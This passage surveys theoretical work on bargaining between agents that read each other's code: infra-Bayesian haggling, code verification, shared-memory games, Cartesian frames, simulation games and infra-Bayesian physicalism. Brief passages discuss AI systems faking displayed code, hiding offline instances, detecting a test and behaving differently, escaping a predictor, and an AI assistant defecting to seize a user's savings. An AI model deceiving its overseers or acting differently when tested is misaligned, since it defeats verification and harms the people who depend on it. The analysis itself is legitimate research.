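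In a repeated game, an infra-Bayesian agent that knows the rules is guaranteed its maximin payoff. Kosoy finds this guarantee disappointing because it doesn't require the agent to learn anything about its opponent. In the demand game, the maximin payoff is only 40 units.

### Opponents that predict the agent

Infra-Bayesianism can also handle some opponents that predict the agent's choices. Alice's hypotheses describe only how her observations depend on her actions, so she can't directly represent Bob knowing what she will do. But she can assume that Bob makes some unknown prediction, and that she would receive infinite utility if it were wrong. If Bob is a perfect predictor, nothing she sees will contradict this assumption. Alice plans for the worst case, which is never a wrong prediction, so she plans as if Bob will be right.

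This works only if a wrong prediction would be discovered. Suppose Bob pressures Alice only if he predicts that she will give in. If she would hold out, pressuring her would prove him wrong, so she can plan as if he won't do it.

Promises are harder. In the earlier game in which one player can send the other $3, suppose Bob sends Alice the money only if he predicts that she would return $4. If he wrongly predicts that she wouldn't, he keeps the money and never finds out that he was wrong. Alice therefore can't rule out this mistake, and being willing to return the money doesn't improve her worst case. The game violates a condition Kosoy calls *pseudocausality*, which requires that what happens doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. A counterpart that reads source code can easily violate this condition, because it can respond to any part of the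 agent's policy, including parts the agent never uses.

### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, describes how infra-Bayesian agents might reach better deals than their maximin payoffs. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave, and these need not be the same for all agents. It then repeats these steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far.
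2. Among these, it finds the ones on which it can secure the highest payoff.
3. It picks one of them at random, according to its prior.
4. It works out the best policy on that hypothesis.
5. It follows this policy until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, and then returns to the first step.

Each hypothesis is a finite-state machine. For each state and each action by the agent, it lists the moves the others might make, without giving them probabilities. One hypothesis lists every move in every situation, so no observation can contradict it and the agent never runs out of hypotheses. In the demand game, an agent with only this hypothesis left demands 40.

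Suppose Alice and Bob haggle in this way over a repeated demand game. Each may start with the hypothesis that the other always demands 40, so both demand 60. Their demands clash, and both discard the hypothesis. They then try other hypotheses under which they could average nearly 60, and these fail too. Each gradually lowers the payoff it holds out for. Once the two payoffs add up to 100 or less, both agents' hypotheses can be true at once. For instance, Alice may suppose that Bob will keep demanding 50 as long as she does, and Bob may suppose the same of Alice.

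In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, lone defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. Both agents start by defecting, because the hypothesis that the other always cooperates is simple and offers the highest payoff. When it fails, they try hypotheses on which they can defect most of the time, and then ones on which they must cooperate more. Where they end up depends on their priors:

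- If the agents are similar enough, they may lower their demands together and settle on mutual cooperation.
- If the first agent has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it probably ends up always cooperating while the second sometimes defects.
- If it has far fewer, it soon becomes willing to accept a payoff of 1. It could still end up cooperating with an opponent that defects half the time, which gives them averages of 1 and 2.5. But it is more likely to fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen and always defect, which leaves both with 1.

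An agent therefore gets more by being slower to give up its ambitious hypotheses. A designer who understood this would want to fill the agent's prior with such hypotheses, so the two sides might compete over priors instead of demands. This seems less dangerous than a commitment race, because two stubborn agents delay the deal rather than lose it, and delay matters little to a patient agent.

### How hagglers come to agree

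Agents with compatible demands must still act on them at the same time. If Alice starts cooperating while Bob is still testing a hypothesis under which he should defect, his defection contradicts her hypothesis and she discards it.

The post's solution is the password hypothesis, under which a particular sequence of moves by the agent gets the others to play their part of an efficient outcome for as long as the agent plays its own. While the agent is entering this password, the others may do anything, so their moves can't contradict the hypothesis. Suppose Alice's password is "cooperate, defect, defect" and Bob's is "defect, defect, cooperate". If they start in the same round, they finish together and then both cooperate, and neither ever sees a reason to stop.

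If the agents finish their passwords at different times, at least one password usually fails and they try others. With enough passwords of varied lengths, they are likely to finish together eventually, but they may use up many passwords before their demands become compatible. If the deal has them alternate between, say, 60/40 and 40/60 splits, they must also start at the same point in the cycle.

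A prior that favours simple hypotheses makes simple outcomes more likely. In the demand game, this should favour a constant 50/50 split over a complicated rotation.

### What the post proves

The main proved result is about what a single agent can secure. Suppose one of its hypotheses, h, is true of the other players, and V(h) is the most the agent can guarantee itself on that hypothesis. Its average payoff is then at least

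V(h) − 3(1 − γ) · |H| · N² · R,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The discount factor γ measures patience: a reward n rounds from now counts γⁿ times as much as one today. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches zero.

The proof relies on the agent always following the most promising hypothesis it has left. Until that hypothesis fails, the agent earns roughly what it expected, which is at least V(h). Each failure causes only a limited loss, and only a finite number of hypotheses can fail. However, the agent may need to be very patient. In the demand game R is 60, so with 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states each, the agent must look about nine million rounds ahead for the formula to limit the loss to 2 units.

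A second proposition extends the result to the infinite set of all such hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. Both results assume that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, so they don't cover opponents that punish a single defection forever.

Neither proposition shows that the players reach an efficient deal. In the demand game, the hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, so the agents can be sure of nearly 40 each, but whether they get the other 20 units depends on two conjectures. One is that agents with enough varied passwords will find the best outcome of any game that has only one Pareto-efficient outcome. The other is that in any two-player game, either the agents end up close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, or one gets only its maximin payoff and the other plays a best response. In the demand game, this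 last possibility would also be efficient, since the best response to an agent that always demands 40 is to demand 60, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it could mean permanent mutual defection.

Kosoy, who supervised the work, calls the argument for efficiency "pretty informal" and says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture. The hypotheses are also very simple. For instance, an opponent that defects at random 1% of the time fits only the hypothesis that allows anything to happen.

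Haggling can fail with three players. In the post's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for 3, 3 and 1, or for 1, 1 and 3, they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, the haggling stops when Alice and Bob reach 2 and are satisfied, with payoffs of 2, 2 and 0. All three would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1.

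### Learning what code means

The hagglers are Cartesian learners. They see only each other's past moves, act only through their own moves, and have no model of themselves. The failure of premise 4 is a reason to stop requiring that an agent's hypotheses describe its opponent completely. Cartesian agents can use incomplete hypotheses too, so the failure is not in itself a reason to adopt an embedded model.

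But the hagglers also never read code. Kosoy says they don't seem to develop a real understanding of their opponents and just keep trying things until something works. This trial and error takes many rounds with the same opponent, but two agents that can read each other's code may meet only once.

Kosoy regards this case as a major unsolved problem. The designers in a program game already know what code in the shared language does. A learning agent would have to learn this by reading the code of many partners and seeing how each behaves. After a thousand encounters, it might have learned which features of a program indicate a firm bargainer. It would then have to apply that knowledge to a stranger in a single encounter, while the stranger did the same to it. It might also have learned the wrong lessons. For example, an agent that relied on the names of functions could have misread the disguised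 program that a language model planned for the Coin Game.

Haggling does not transfer easily to this setting. Two agents that meet repeatedly can settle into a deal and keep it, but an agent with a new partner each time has no deal to return to. The haggling post suggests that such agents might need hypotheses in which increasingly large shares of the population cooperate. Kosoy also hopes agents could do much of their haggling in thought before they meet, with computing time playing the role of Demski's logical time. Kosoy believes the problem has a solution but has only vague ideas about what it is.

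### Five possible theories

It is also unclear what kind of theory to expect. Kosoy describes five possibilities, each named as if it were a country:

- **Nihiland:** there is no coherent theory of rational agents, even for an agent on its own.
- **Discordia:** there is a theory for single agents but none for several. Since no principle of rationality rules out failed deals, even very sophisticated agents probably often end up in conflict.
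- **Linguistica:** there is a theory for several agents, but it gives strong guarantees only to agents of the same type. Agents that use different reflective oracles would be of different types.
- **Economica:** one theory covers all agents, but it includes requirements that make sense only because other agents exist.
- **Harmonia:** any agent that meets the right standards for acting on its own will also do well with others like it.

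Kosoy thinks the first two are unlikely and the other three plausible. Haggling could fit Economica, if agents reach efficient deals only because researchers choose their learning algorithms for that purpose, or Harmonia, if any sufficiently good learner would reach them. In Linguistica, two AI systems from different developers might bargain badly with each other no matter how capable they were, even if each bargained well with its own copies.

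## Verifying the code and locating the agent's boundary

Reading the other side's code doesn't help a bargainer if that code is fake. The program game's fifth premise rules this out by assuming that the code each side sees is the code that runs, and that reading or running it changes nothing else. Whether this premise is true depends on who controls the computers.

### Is the code genuine?

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives inspection as one reason to hope that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would avoid costly conflict. Each AGI could copy itself and let the other side study the copy until it understood the original's commitments. A reader of the post asked in the comments how anyone would know that the copy was accurate. A co-author replied that, to their knowledge, no paper on open-source game theory really discusses how an agent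 could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code. The three had assumed that AGIs might solve such practical problems in ways we can't anticipate, but AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. Later work by Duclaux and colleagues on partly visible code doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the accuracy of each program's signal as given.

Bob can cheat by showing Alice a modified copy of his code, or by changing his code after she inspects it. He can also show her a true copy but hide other instances of himself, perhaps offline and set to start on a certain date. Even a true copy may have no connection to what Bob does. If two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons, each may read the other's program correctly without knowing whether that program's output moves the other's finger.

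Alice could ask to read the code from the machine Bob is using to talk to her, but this wouldn't tell her about instances of Bob on other machines. A digital signature could show that the code hasn't changed since someone signed it, but that proves little if Bob holds the key. Most solutions therefore need a third party to sign the code or run the server. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* explains that early writers on AI safety often used "checking each other's source codes" as shorthand for agents that understand each other's workings. Those writers expected advanced AI to have a fairly elegant design, unlike a large neural network.

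Alice and Bob could also avoid showing each other anything. Each would send a negotiating program to a closed arena, where the two programs read each other and only the resulting deal comes out. This physically implements a program game. Bob's negotiator no longer has to resemble Bob, but both sides have to trust whoever runs the arena, and something has to bind them to the result.

### Putting a probability on fakes

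An ordinary game can include doubt about the code. In the demand game, let v be the probability that the program Bob displays is the one that will run.

Let v be the probability that the program the other agent displays is real. Suppose the displayed program demands 50, and that if it is fake, the real one demands 60. Alice gets an average of 50v by demanding 50 and a guaranteed 40 by demanding 40, so she should demand 50 only if v is above 80%. Now suppose he displays Firm, which always demands 60, and that if it is fake, the real program demands 40. Alice gets an average of 60(1 − v) by demanding 60 and still gets a guaranteed 40 by demanding 40, so she should demand 40 if v is above 1/3.

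Threats therefore need much less credibility than fair offers do. If better verification raised v from 30% to 40%, Alice would start yielding to Firm but would still not trust a fair program enough to ask for half. Clifton and colleagues warn more generally that making commitments somewhat more credible could encourage threats and increase the total losses from conflict.

Alice might give up some units to find out whether a fair program is genuine. Inspecting it is worth most to her when v is exactly 80%. Inspection then raises her average from 40 units to 48, so she should give up at most 8 units for it. When v is 95%, inspection is worth only 2 units.

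In practice, v depends on what Bob can gain by showing a fake program. A hidden demand of 60 earns him nothing if Alice trusts his fair program and demands 50, but it earns him 60 if she doubts the program and retreats to 40, so her doubt gives him a reason to cheat.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob gains from a fake when Alice trusts him. Suppose he displays FairBot, which may be genuine or may hide a program that always defects. Alice can trust the display and cooperate, or pay 0.1 to inspect it and defect if it is a fake. With the usual payoffs, and Alice's first, the game is:

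| | Bob's FairBot is genuine | Bob's FairBot is a fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice inspects it** | 2.9, 3 | 0.9, 1 |

In the equilibrium where Alice sometimes trusts Bob, she inspects half the time and he fakes his program one time in ten. So v is 90%, and the game determines how much doubt is reasonable for Alice. The calculation requires a complete list of what Bob might be hiding, and it assumes that inspection does nothing except inform Alice.

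### What inspection changes

Inspection often puts the inspected party at risk. In the earlier example, a country kept inspectors out because they would have discovered where to attack. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two AGIs in this position could let copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a deal. Handing over a copy is also risky, particularly for an AI that has no copies elsewhere.

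A program that is run as a test may detect this and behave differently. Alice can't always avoid running Bob's code, because a complex opponent's willingness to fight may not reduce to a short description. She might have to simulate what he would do in many hypothetical situations, which would take a lot of computation. Bob could make himself easier to understand by building a more transparent successor, but this takes time, and he may fear falling behind in the meantime.

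An ordinary game can represent most of this by adding moves and lowering payoffs. If reading Bob's code reveals a weakness, the modeller adds a later move in which Alice attacks. A program that can change whoever runs it is harder to represent, because the change may affect who is playing and what they can do.

### Two programs in one memory

In a program game, the interpreter that runs the two programs is outside both, and neither program can alter the other or the interpreter.

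Core War, a game for programmers, offers no such protection. Two programs share a block of memory and try to destroy each other. *Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a variant for testing embedded agents. In this variant, memory is a loop of slots that hold values, and some slots also hold money. Each agent is essentially a pointer to the instruction it will execute next. Agents have no input or output channels. They gather information by jumping to different instructions depending on what a slot contains, and they act mostly by changing what slots contain. An agent that executes an invalid instruction dies, so an agent can kill an opponent by writing one in its path.

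In the demand game played in this memory, Alice and Bob each write a demand in a slot, and after 1,000 steps a referee program reads both slots and pays out. Alice could replace Bob's 60 with a 40 just before the referee reads it. She could also rewrite the part of Bob's code that produces the 60, or rewrite the referee. Demanding 60 is no longer simply an action available to Bob, because the 60 has to stay in his slot until the referee reads it.

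The set of players isn't fixed either. Suppose Alice copies her code over Bob's and leaves his pointer running. If an agent is its pointer, Bob is still alive and collecting money but now runs Alice's code, whereas if an agent is its code, there are two Alices and no Bob. A commenter on the proposal objected that scoring agents by the money they collect requires a hard-coded decision about where each agent ends.

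Shared memory also allows friendlier moves. Alice and Bob could merge into one program that pursues a mixture of their goals. They could also use an empty stretch of memory to write a successor program whose only goal is to carry out their deal, then hand it the money. Clifton and colleagues call building such a successor a "value handshake". Verification is easier if both sides can watch the successor being written, but they still have to decide whether it should divide the money 60/40 or 50/50.

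The programmers who write the agents are still playing an ordinary game. Memory is finite, the rules are deterministic, and a time limit ends the run, so each pair of programs earns definite amounts of money. The proposal acknowledges that its designers are outside the world. However, the results about program games don't carry over, because the programs no longer affect payoffs only through the demands they choose. A program that always demands 40 used to guarantee its owner 40 units, but now it guarantees nothing because the opponent may overwrite it. Tennenholtz's folk theorem for the demand game depended on that guarantee.

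The proposal also needs a reliable predictor that can run an agent without letting it escape or move the money. The proposed options are to give the predictor read-only memory, give it ten turns for each of the agent's, or place it outside the world. Read-only memory and a place outside the world would each restore some of the protection that a program game's interpreter has. Whether two real programs are playing a program game or something closer to Core War therefore depends partly on engineering.

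### The boundary as an abstraction

According to John Wentworth, a researcher who studies abstraction, the boundary between an agent and its environment exists only in a zoomed-out description of the world.

Wentworth's example is a laptop running a short script that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The script specifies that 63 will appear on the screen, but it doesn't specify the voltage in any transistor. Someone across the room couldn't detect those voltages anyway, because noise in between wipes out such details. Only a summary of the laptop's state reaches that person, and this is the output. Similarly, only a summary of the distant world reaches the laptop, and this is the input. The abstraction leaks if anything else about the running program is visible from outside.

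An agent's actions and observations are summaries of the same kind. A Cartesian model is legitimate to the extent that nothing else passes between the agent and the world. The exact position of the boundary often matters little, at least for inputs. For example, one can draw it at a person's eye or at the optic nerve, since both carry much the same information about distant objects.

By this standard, reading source code doesn't necessarily break the boundary, because source code is already a high-level description and the program game includes it among the things that pass between the players. The boundary can break when one player learns something about the other that isn't in the code, as Alice may if she measures how long Bob's computer takes to answer. With the button-pressing robots, the problem is instead that the high-level description predicts a press that the physical machine may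 not make. In Core War, each program's internal details are open to the other, so little of the boundary is left.

Which details leak also depends on the observer's instruments, so a boundary that holds against one counterpart may fail against another with better sensors. A bargainer with much at stake will look for leaks, and ordinary noise may not hide them.

### Many frames for one world

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) don't look for a single correct boundary. *Cartesian Frames* defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world a·e to each pair. A frame is like a payoff table with worlds in its cells instead of payoffs, where the agent chooses the row and the environment chooses the column.

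The same worlds allow many frames. The agent can be a company in one frame, its sales department in another and a single salesperson in a third. In a program game, one frame treats the designer as the agent and the program as part of the environment, while another treats the program as the agent. According to *Boundaries vs Frames*, every division of objects into inside and outside gives a frame, but some frames correspond to no such division. An agent whose code is scattered across Core War's memory might still have a frame.

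Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines precise versions of output and input for frames. Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which Bob demands 60.

- Alice *controls* S if one of her options puts the world in S whatever the environment does, and another keeps it out of S whatever the environment does.
- Alice *observes* S if, for any two of her options a₀ and a₁, she has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever its result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't.

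*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that no agent can both control and observe the same S, except in frames where the agent has options but there are no possible environments.

To see why, suppose Alice both controls and observes S, and pick any column. Because she controls S, some option a₁ leads into S in that column and some option a₀ leads out of it. Because she observes S, she also has an option a₂ that gives the same result as a₀ whenever a₂'s result is in S, and the same result as a₁ whenever it isn't. In this column, a₂'s result can't be in S, because it would then equal the result of a₀, which is outside S. It can't be outside S either, because it would then equal the result of a₁, which is in S.

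The argument requires only one column in which Alice's choice affects whether S holds. She therefore can't observe Bob's demand if, in even one possible environment, her choice would change whether he demands 60.

This limits what mutual inspection can achieve. Suppose the game consists only of Alice and Bob, so that each is the other's environment, and each controls whether their own demand is 60. If Alice observes whether Bob demands 60, she has the option of demanding 60 exactly when he doesn't. His choice would then change her demand, so he can't observe it. At most one of them can observe what the other demands. Garrabrant reads the theorem as a hint of a direction in time, in which the facts an agent observes come before the facts it controls. On this reading, if Alice and Bob each observed the other's demand, each demand would have to come before the other, which is impossible.

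Programs in a program game read each other, but reading is weaker than observing in Garrabrant's sense. Suppose each world records Bob's program and both demands. To observe whether Bob has submitted Firm, Alice would need, for any two programs she could submit, a third that leads to the same demands on both sides as the first against Firm and as the second against everything else. Suppose the first always demands 40 and the second is Twin, which splits equally only with exact copies of itself. The third program would have to get an even split from Bob's Twin, so it would have to be an exact copy of Twin. But Twin demands 60 from Firm, not 40, so no such program exists. Alice therefore cannot always respond to Bob's code as she likes, even though she can read all of it, because his program also reads hers.

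The modeller still has to decide which columns belong in the table. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (Garrabrant, 2020) combines a version of Alice who is committed to cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with one who is committed to defecting. The combined frame gives Bob four options: cooperate, defect, copy Alice's move or do the opposite. The last two are real options if Bob can see Alice's move and spurious otherwise. The modeller can't determine which from the mathematics, because it depends on the facts about access and verification that the program game assumes.

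Frames can also show when two supposed players aren't separate. Garrabrant's *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a way to join two agents into a team that makes both agents' choices. If one agent can ensure something that the other can prevent, the joint frame has no possible worlds. For instance, one might describe Alice in the shared memory as able to ensure that Bob's slot reads 40, and Bob as able to ensure that it reads 60. These descriptions can't both be true of the same game. The slot's final value depends on who writes last, or on who is still running by then.

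The theory describes what agents could do, but doesn't cover their utilities or what they will or should do. It also starts by assuming that an agent is free to choose among its options. This assumption causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent reasons about options that its own code rules out.

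## Copies, simulations and physicalist agents

Suppose Bob can run Alice's code before he makes his demand in the demand game. Alice then can't tell whether she is the real negotiator or a copy that Bob is running to predict her. If she is the copy, her demand earns her nothing directly, but Bob will see it and respond. The copy and the real Alice run the same code, so they will make the same demand. If Bob always gives his best reply, Alice should demand 60, and he will demand 40. If she were sure she was real, she might instead expect Bob to demand 60, and so demand only 40.

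This case violates the last premise of the program game, that each program runs once and payoffs depend only on the actions. Alice's program runs twice, and if she cares what happens to the copy, her payoff depends on more than the two demands. Ordinary game theory can model the extra run by treating simulation as a move.

### Simulation as a move

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what they will do. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and the profit. When Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects it to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

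Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox first, and the assistant can't react to being tested. In one equilibrium, the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, the assistant defects less often, but Alice still simulates it five times in six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

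In the demand game, simulation can favour the player who gets simulated. If Alice gained even slightly from the act of simulating Bob, she would always do it and then give her best reply. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the simulated player then effectively commits first, so Bob demands 60 and Alice gets 40. The result assumes that a player who simulates never carries out a threat to clash. Simulation can also leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

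### Simulations inside simulations

In this model only one side simulates, and the simulated player can't use the doubt about whether it is real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives both players a device that simulates the two of them facing the same choice and shows them the result before they act. The simulated pair has the same device, so it may first watch a simulation of its own, and so on. Each time, there is a small probability, say 1%, that the device doesn't run and the pair must act immediately. The last pair to be simulated therefore acts first, without having seen a simulation, and the real pair acts after watching all the simulated pairs.

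Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has to act is real with probability 1%, and in that case defecting earns 5. With probability 99% it is simulated. If it defects then, the pair one level up will see this and defect too, as will every later pair, so the real players get 1 each. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, while cooperating is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the real game is played only once. With these payoffs, it remains an equilibrium as long as the device agrees to simulate at least half the time.

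A single simulation would not work, because players who had watched it would know they were real and would defect. A fixed limit on the number of simulations fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a similar reason. Players who have watched the maximum number know they are real, so they defect whatever they saw. The pair below them then has no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies to each pair further down the chain.

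The main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, meaning that the same strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both. If the device runs a simulation with probability p, the real players see exactly k nested simulations with probability pᵏ(1 − p). In a repeated game with discount factor p, the round that follows k earlier ones has the same weight. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore also holds for this game, with any number of players.

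In the demand game, the number of simulations can also replace a joint coin toss. Alice and Bob could divide the units 60/40 after an even number and 50/50 after an odd number, so that Alice gets about 55 on average and Bob about 45 when p is 99%. But the theorem also supports wasteful and extortionate deals. A player might insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if they all gain, since each would have to agree to take part.

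The equivalence has three important conditions:

- Both players watch the same simulations.
- A simulated situation looks exactly like the real one.
- Only the real players' actions affect payoffs.

The probability of a further simulation may vary with depth, in which case the repeated game's discounting changes to match. Making simulations look real is easy when a trusted third party runs two small programs whose only input is a list of earlier outcomes. It is much harder when the agents have to act through their owners' online bank accounts, because someone would have to build a convincing copy of the bank.

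### What the equivalence leaves out

In recursive joint simulation, each run of Alice's program has seen a different number of simulations, so no two runs act on the same information. The most common rules for reasoning about one's own location therefore give the same probability that she is real. In simpler cases, they give different probabilities. Suppose Bob tosses a coin and simulates Alice only if it lands tails, and she sees neither the coin nor the simulation. She may be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. One rule gives each possibility a probability of 1/3, so she is real with probability 2/3. Another gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits the other 1/2 equally between the two tails possibilities, so she is real with probability 3/4.

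The condition that only real actions matter also rules out threats against simulated agents. The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a threat of this kind in 2004, in a story where copies of a villain called Dr. Evil face torture unless they cooperate. An agent that cares only about the real world can ignore such a threat, and Kovarik and colleagues think it natural for designers to build such agents.

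Now suppose that Alice does care about her copies. In reality Bob will give in to a demand of 60, but he also runs N copies of her and imposes a loss of 10 on each copy that demands 60. If every copy counts separately, demanding 60 is worth 60 − 10N to her. With three copies this is 30, so she does better to demand 40. If identical copies count only once, demanding 60 is worth 50 however many copies Bob runs, so the threat fails. An ordinary game can represent both cases, but only after the modeller has decided how copies count.

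Alice may also care which programs Bob runs, whatever they each demand. For example, she might object if he simulates people in distress to predict her. A modeller could lower her payoff when this happens, but would first have to decide what counts as running a program. It is unclear whether Bob runs Alice's program if he only proves a theorem about its output, or works out only part of it.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

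Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism defines mathematically what it means for the universe to run a program. Kosoy later renamed it *formal computational realism* to bring the name closer to academic philosophy's terminology. Kosoy says one can even see it as a rejection of physicalism, since it holds that a theory of physics is meaningless without beliefs about computable mathematics.

The theory starts from a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most of these assignments are wrong, but the agent hasn't done enough computing to know which. A second set, Φ, contains the possible states or histories of the physical world. Different hypotheses can describe that world in different terms, such as particles or fields.

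A hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a list from Γ and x a physical state from Φ. As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, using a set lets the agent leave some questions entirely open. The pairs also link computation to physics. If a computer prints a program's output, for example, the hypothesis allows only pairs in which the printed number matches the list. (The weights in a distribution may add up to less than 1, so the agent can discard cases without rescaling the others.)

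The bridge transform adds a third element, α, which is the set of all the lists that the physical world leaves open. If every list in α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. If the lists disagree, nothing in the physical world depends on which of them is right. The transform keeps every distribution over triples (y, α, x) that passes two tests:

1. The list y always belongs to α.
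2. Take any rule s that replaces each list with a list from Γ. Change y to s(y), discard the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. Θ must allow the resulting weights on pairs of lists and physical states.

The replacement test lets one change a program's output freely as long as the change makes no physical difference. In a podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explained the idea by comparing a world where a program returns 0 with one where it returns 1. If the two worlds would look completely different, the universe is running the program, but if they would look the same, there is no reason to think so.

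### A universe with two programs

Suppose Alice's program, A, outputs a demand of 40 or 60. Bob's program, B, reads A, works out its output and demands the rest. The only machine in this universe is Bob's, and its screen shows B's demand. Alice's hypothesis leaves A's output open, so it allows two cases: A outputs 40 and the screen shows 60, or A outputs 60 and the screen shows 40.

When the screen shows 60, α contains only the list on which A outputs 40. If α contained a list on which A outputs 60, the replacement test would let us change A's output to 60 while the screen still showed 60, which the hypothesis rules out. The universe therefore runs A, although no machine is running it for Alice. This holds whether B simulates A or proves a theorem about it. If A could also output 50 and B checked only whether A demands more than 50, the universe would run A only in part.

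If Firm replaces B, the screen shows 60 whatever A outputs, so α can contain both lists, and the universe need not be running A. In an intermediate case, B reads A half the time and otherwise demands 60. The screen then always shows 60 if A outputs 40, but shows 40 half the time and 60 the other half if A outputs 60. These two distributions overlap by 50%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability one can give to A not running.

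### Choosing an output

A physicalist agent's loss depends on the list of outputs, y, and on which programs the universe runs, described by α. The loss does not depend directly on the physical state. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent therefore sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. If Alice were a physicalist agent who wanted paperclips, Bob could presumably keep his side of a bargain by simulating them.

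To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that its own source code returns a certain output. It keeps only the cases where this is true and finds the highest expected loss among the remaining distributions. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

Let Alice's loss be 100 minus her demand if the universe runs A and the two demands are compatible, and 100 otherwise. Her worst-case losses are:

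| Universe | A outputs 40 | A outputs 60 | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's program reads A | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Firm, with no machine for Alice | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Firm, with a second screen showing A's output | 60 | 100 | 40 |

When Bob's program B reads A, Alice demands 60 because B will respond by demanding 40. When Bob submits Firm and Alice has no machine, she may not exist in that universe, so that universe doesn't affect her choice. If she has a screen of her own, she gives way to Firm, as a Cartesian designer would.

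Kosoy and Appel let an option fix Alice's output only for histories whose earlier steps the universe has also run. They add this restriction because Bob could run Alice's program with false memories of an earlier negotiation. If she had to take responsibility for what it did there, she could never trust her own memory, and so could never learn.

The number of copies does not matter here. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors also counts as two, or whether one with thicker wires does. It only matters whether the universe runs Alice's program on a given input, so three copies of her that suffer the same punishment count as one.

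### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The transform fails if Alice's hypothesis is a single ordinary distribution. In the earlier universe with Firm and no machine for Alice, suppose she gives probability 1/2 to each of A's possible outputs. Let m be the probability that the universe doesn't run A, and let r₄₀ and r₆₀ be the probabilities that it runs A and gets 40 or 60, respectively.

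Now apply the replacement test by changing A's output to 60 wherever possible. This works in the cases where the universe doesn't run A, while the cases where it runs A and gets 40 drop out. The total weight on an output of 60 is then m + r₆₀, and the hypothesis limits this to 1/2. Changing the output to 40 gives m + r₄₀ ≤ 1/2 in the same way. Adding the two gives

2m + r₄₀ + r₆₀ ≤ 1.

But m, r₄₀ and r₆₀ add up to 1, so m must be 0. The universe would have to be running A, even though nothing in it depends on A. If the hypothesis instead contains every distribution over A's outputs, both limits rise to 1 and m can take any value.

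A single distribution would also distort Alice's decisions. Suppose she was 99% sure that she would demand 40. The cases in which she demands 60 would then have only 1% of the weight, and the theory doesn't scale this back up. Her expected loss from demanding 60 could therefore be at most 1, so that demand would look nearly perfect just because she was unlikely to make it. Leaving her own output open lets her compare both demands at full weight.

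### Monotonicity and threats

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Even in the universe with Firm and no machine for Alice, the transform allows for the possibility that a more detailed description of the physics would reveal a hidden process that depends on A.

The agent plans for the worst case, in which a program runs even if the agent wants it not to. Its loss function therefore has to satisfy the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs never makes things worse. It follows that nothing can be worse for an agent than the destruction of everything it cares about, which for a selfish agent is its own death.

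This is the strongest objection to the theory, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several replies: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be flawed, or perhaps we should accept the strange conclusion.

Monotonicity would, however, protect a bargainer from one kind of threat. Bob can't pressure Alice by threatening to run a program, because she can't prefer that it not run. In Kosoy and Appel's example of a selfish agent, the loss depends only on the copy that does best. Bob could punish any number of simulated Alices without changing her loss, as long as one Alice still got 60. He could still threaten to delete her, and no other threat would be worse.

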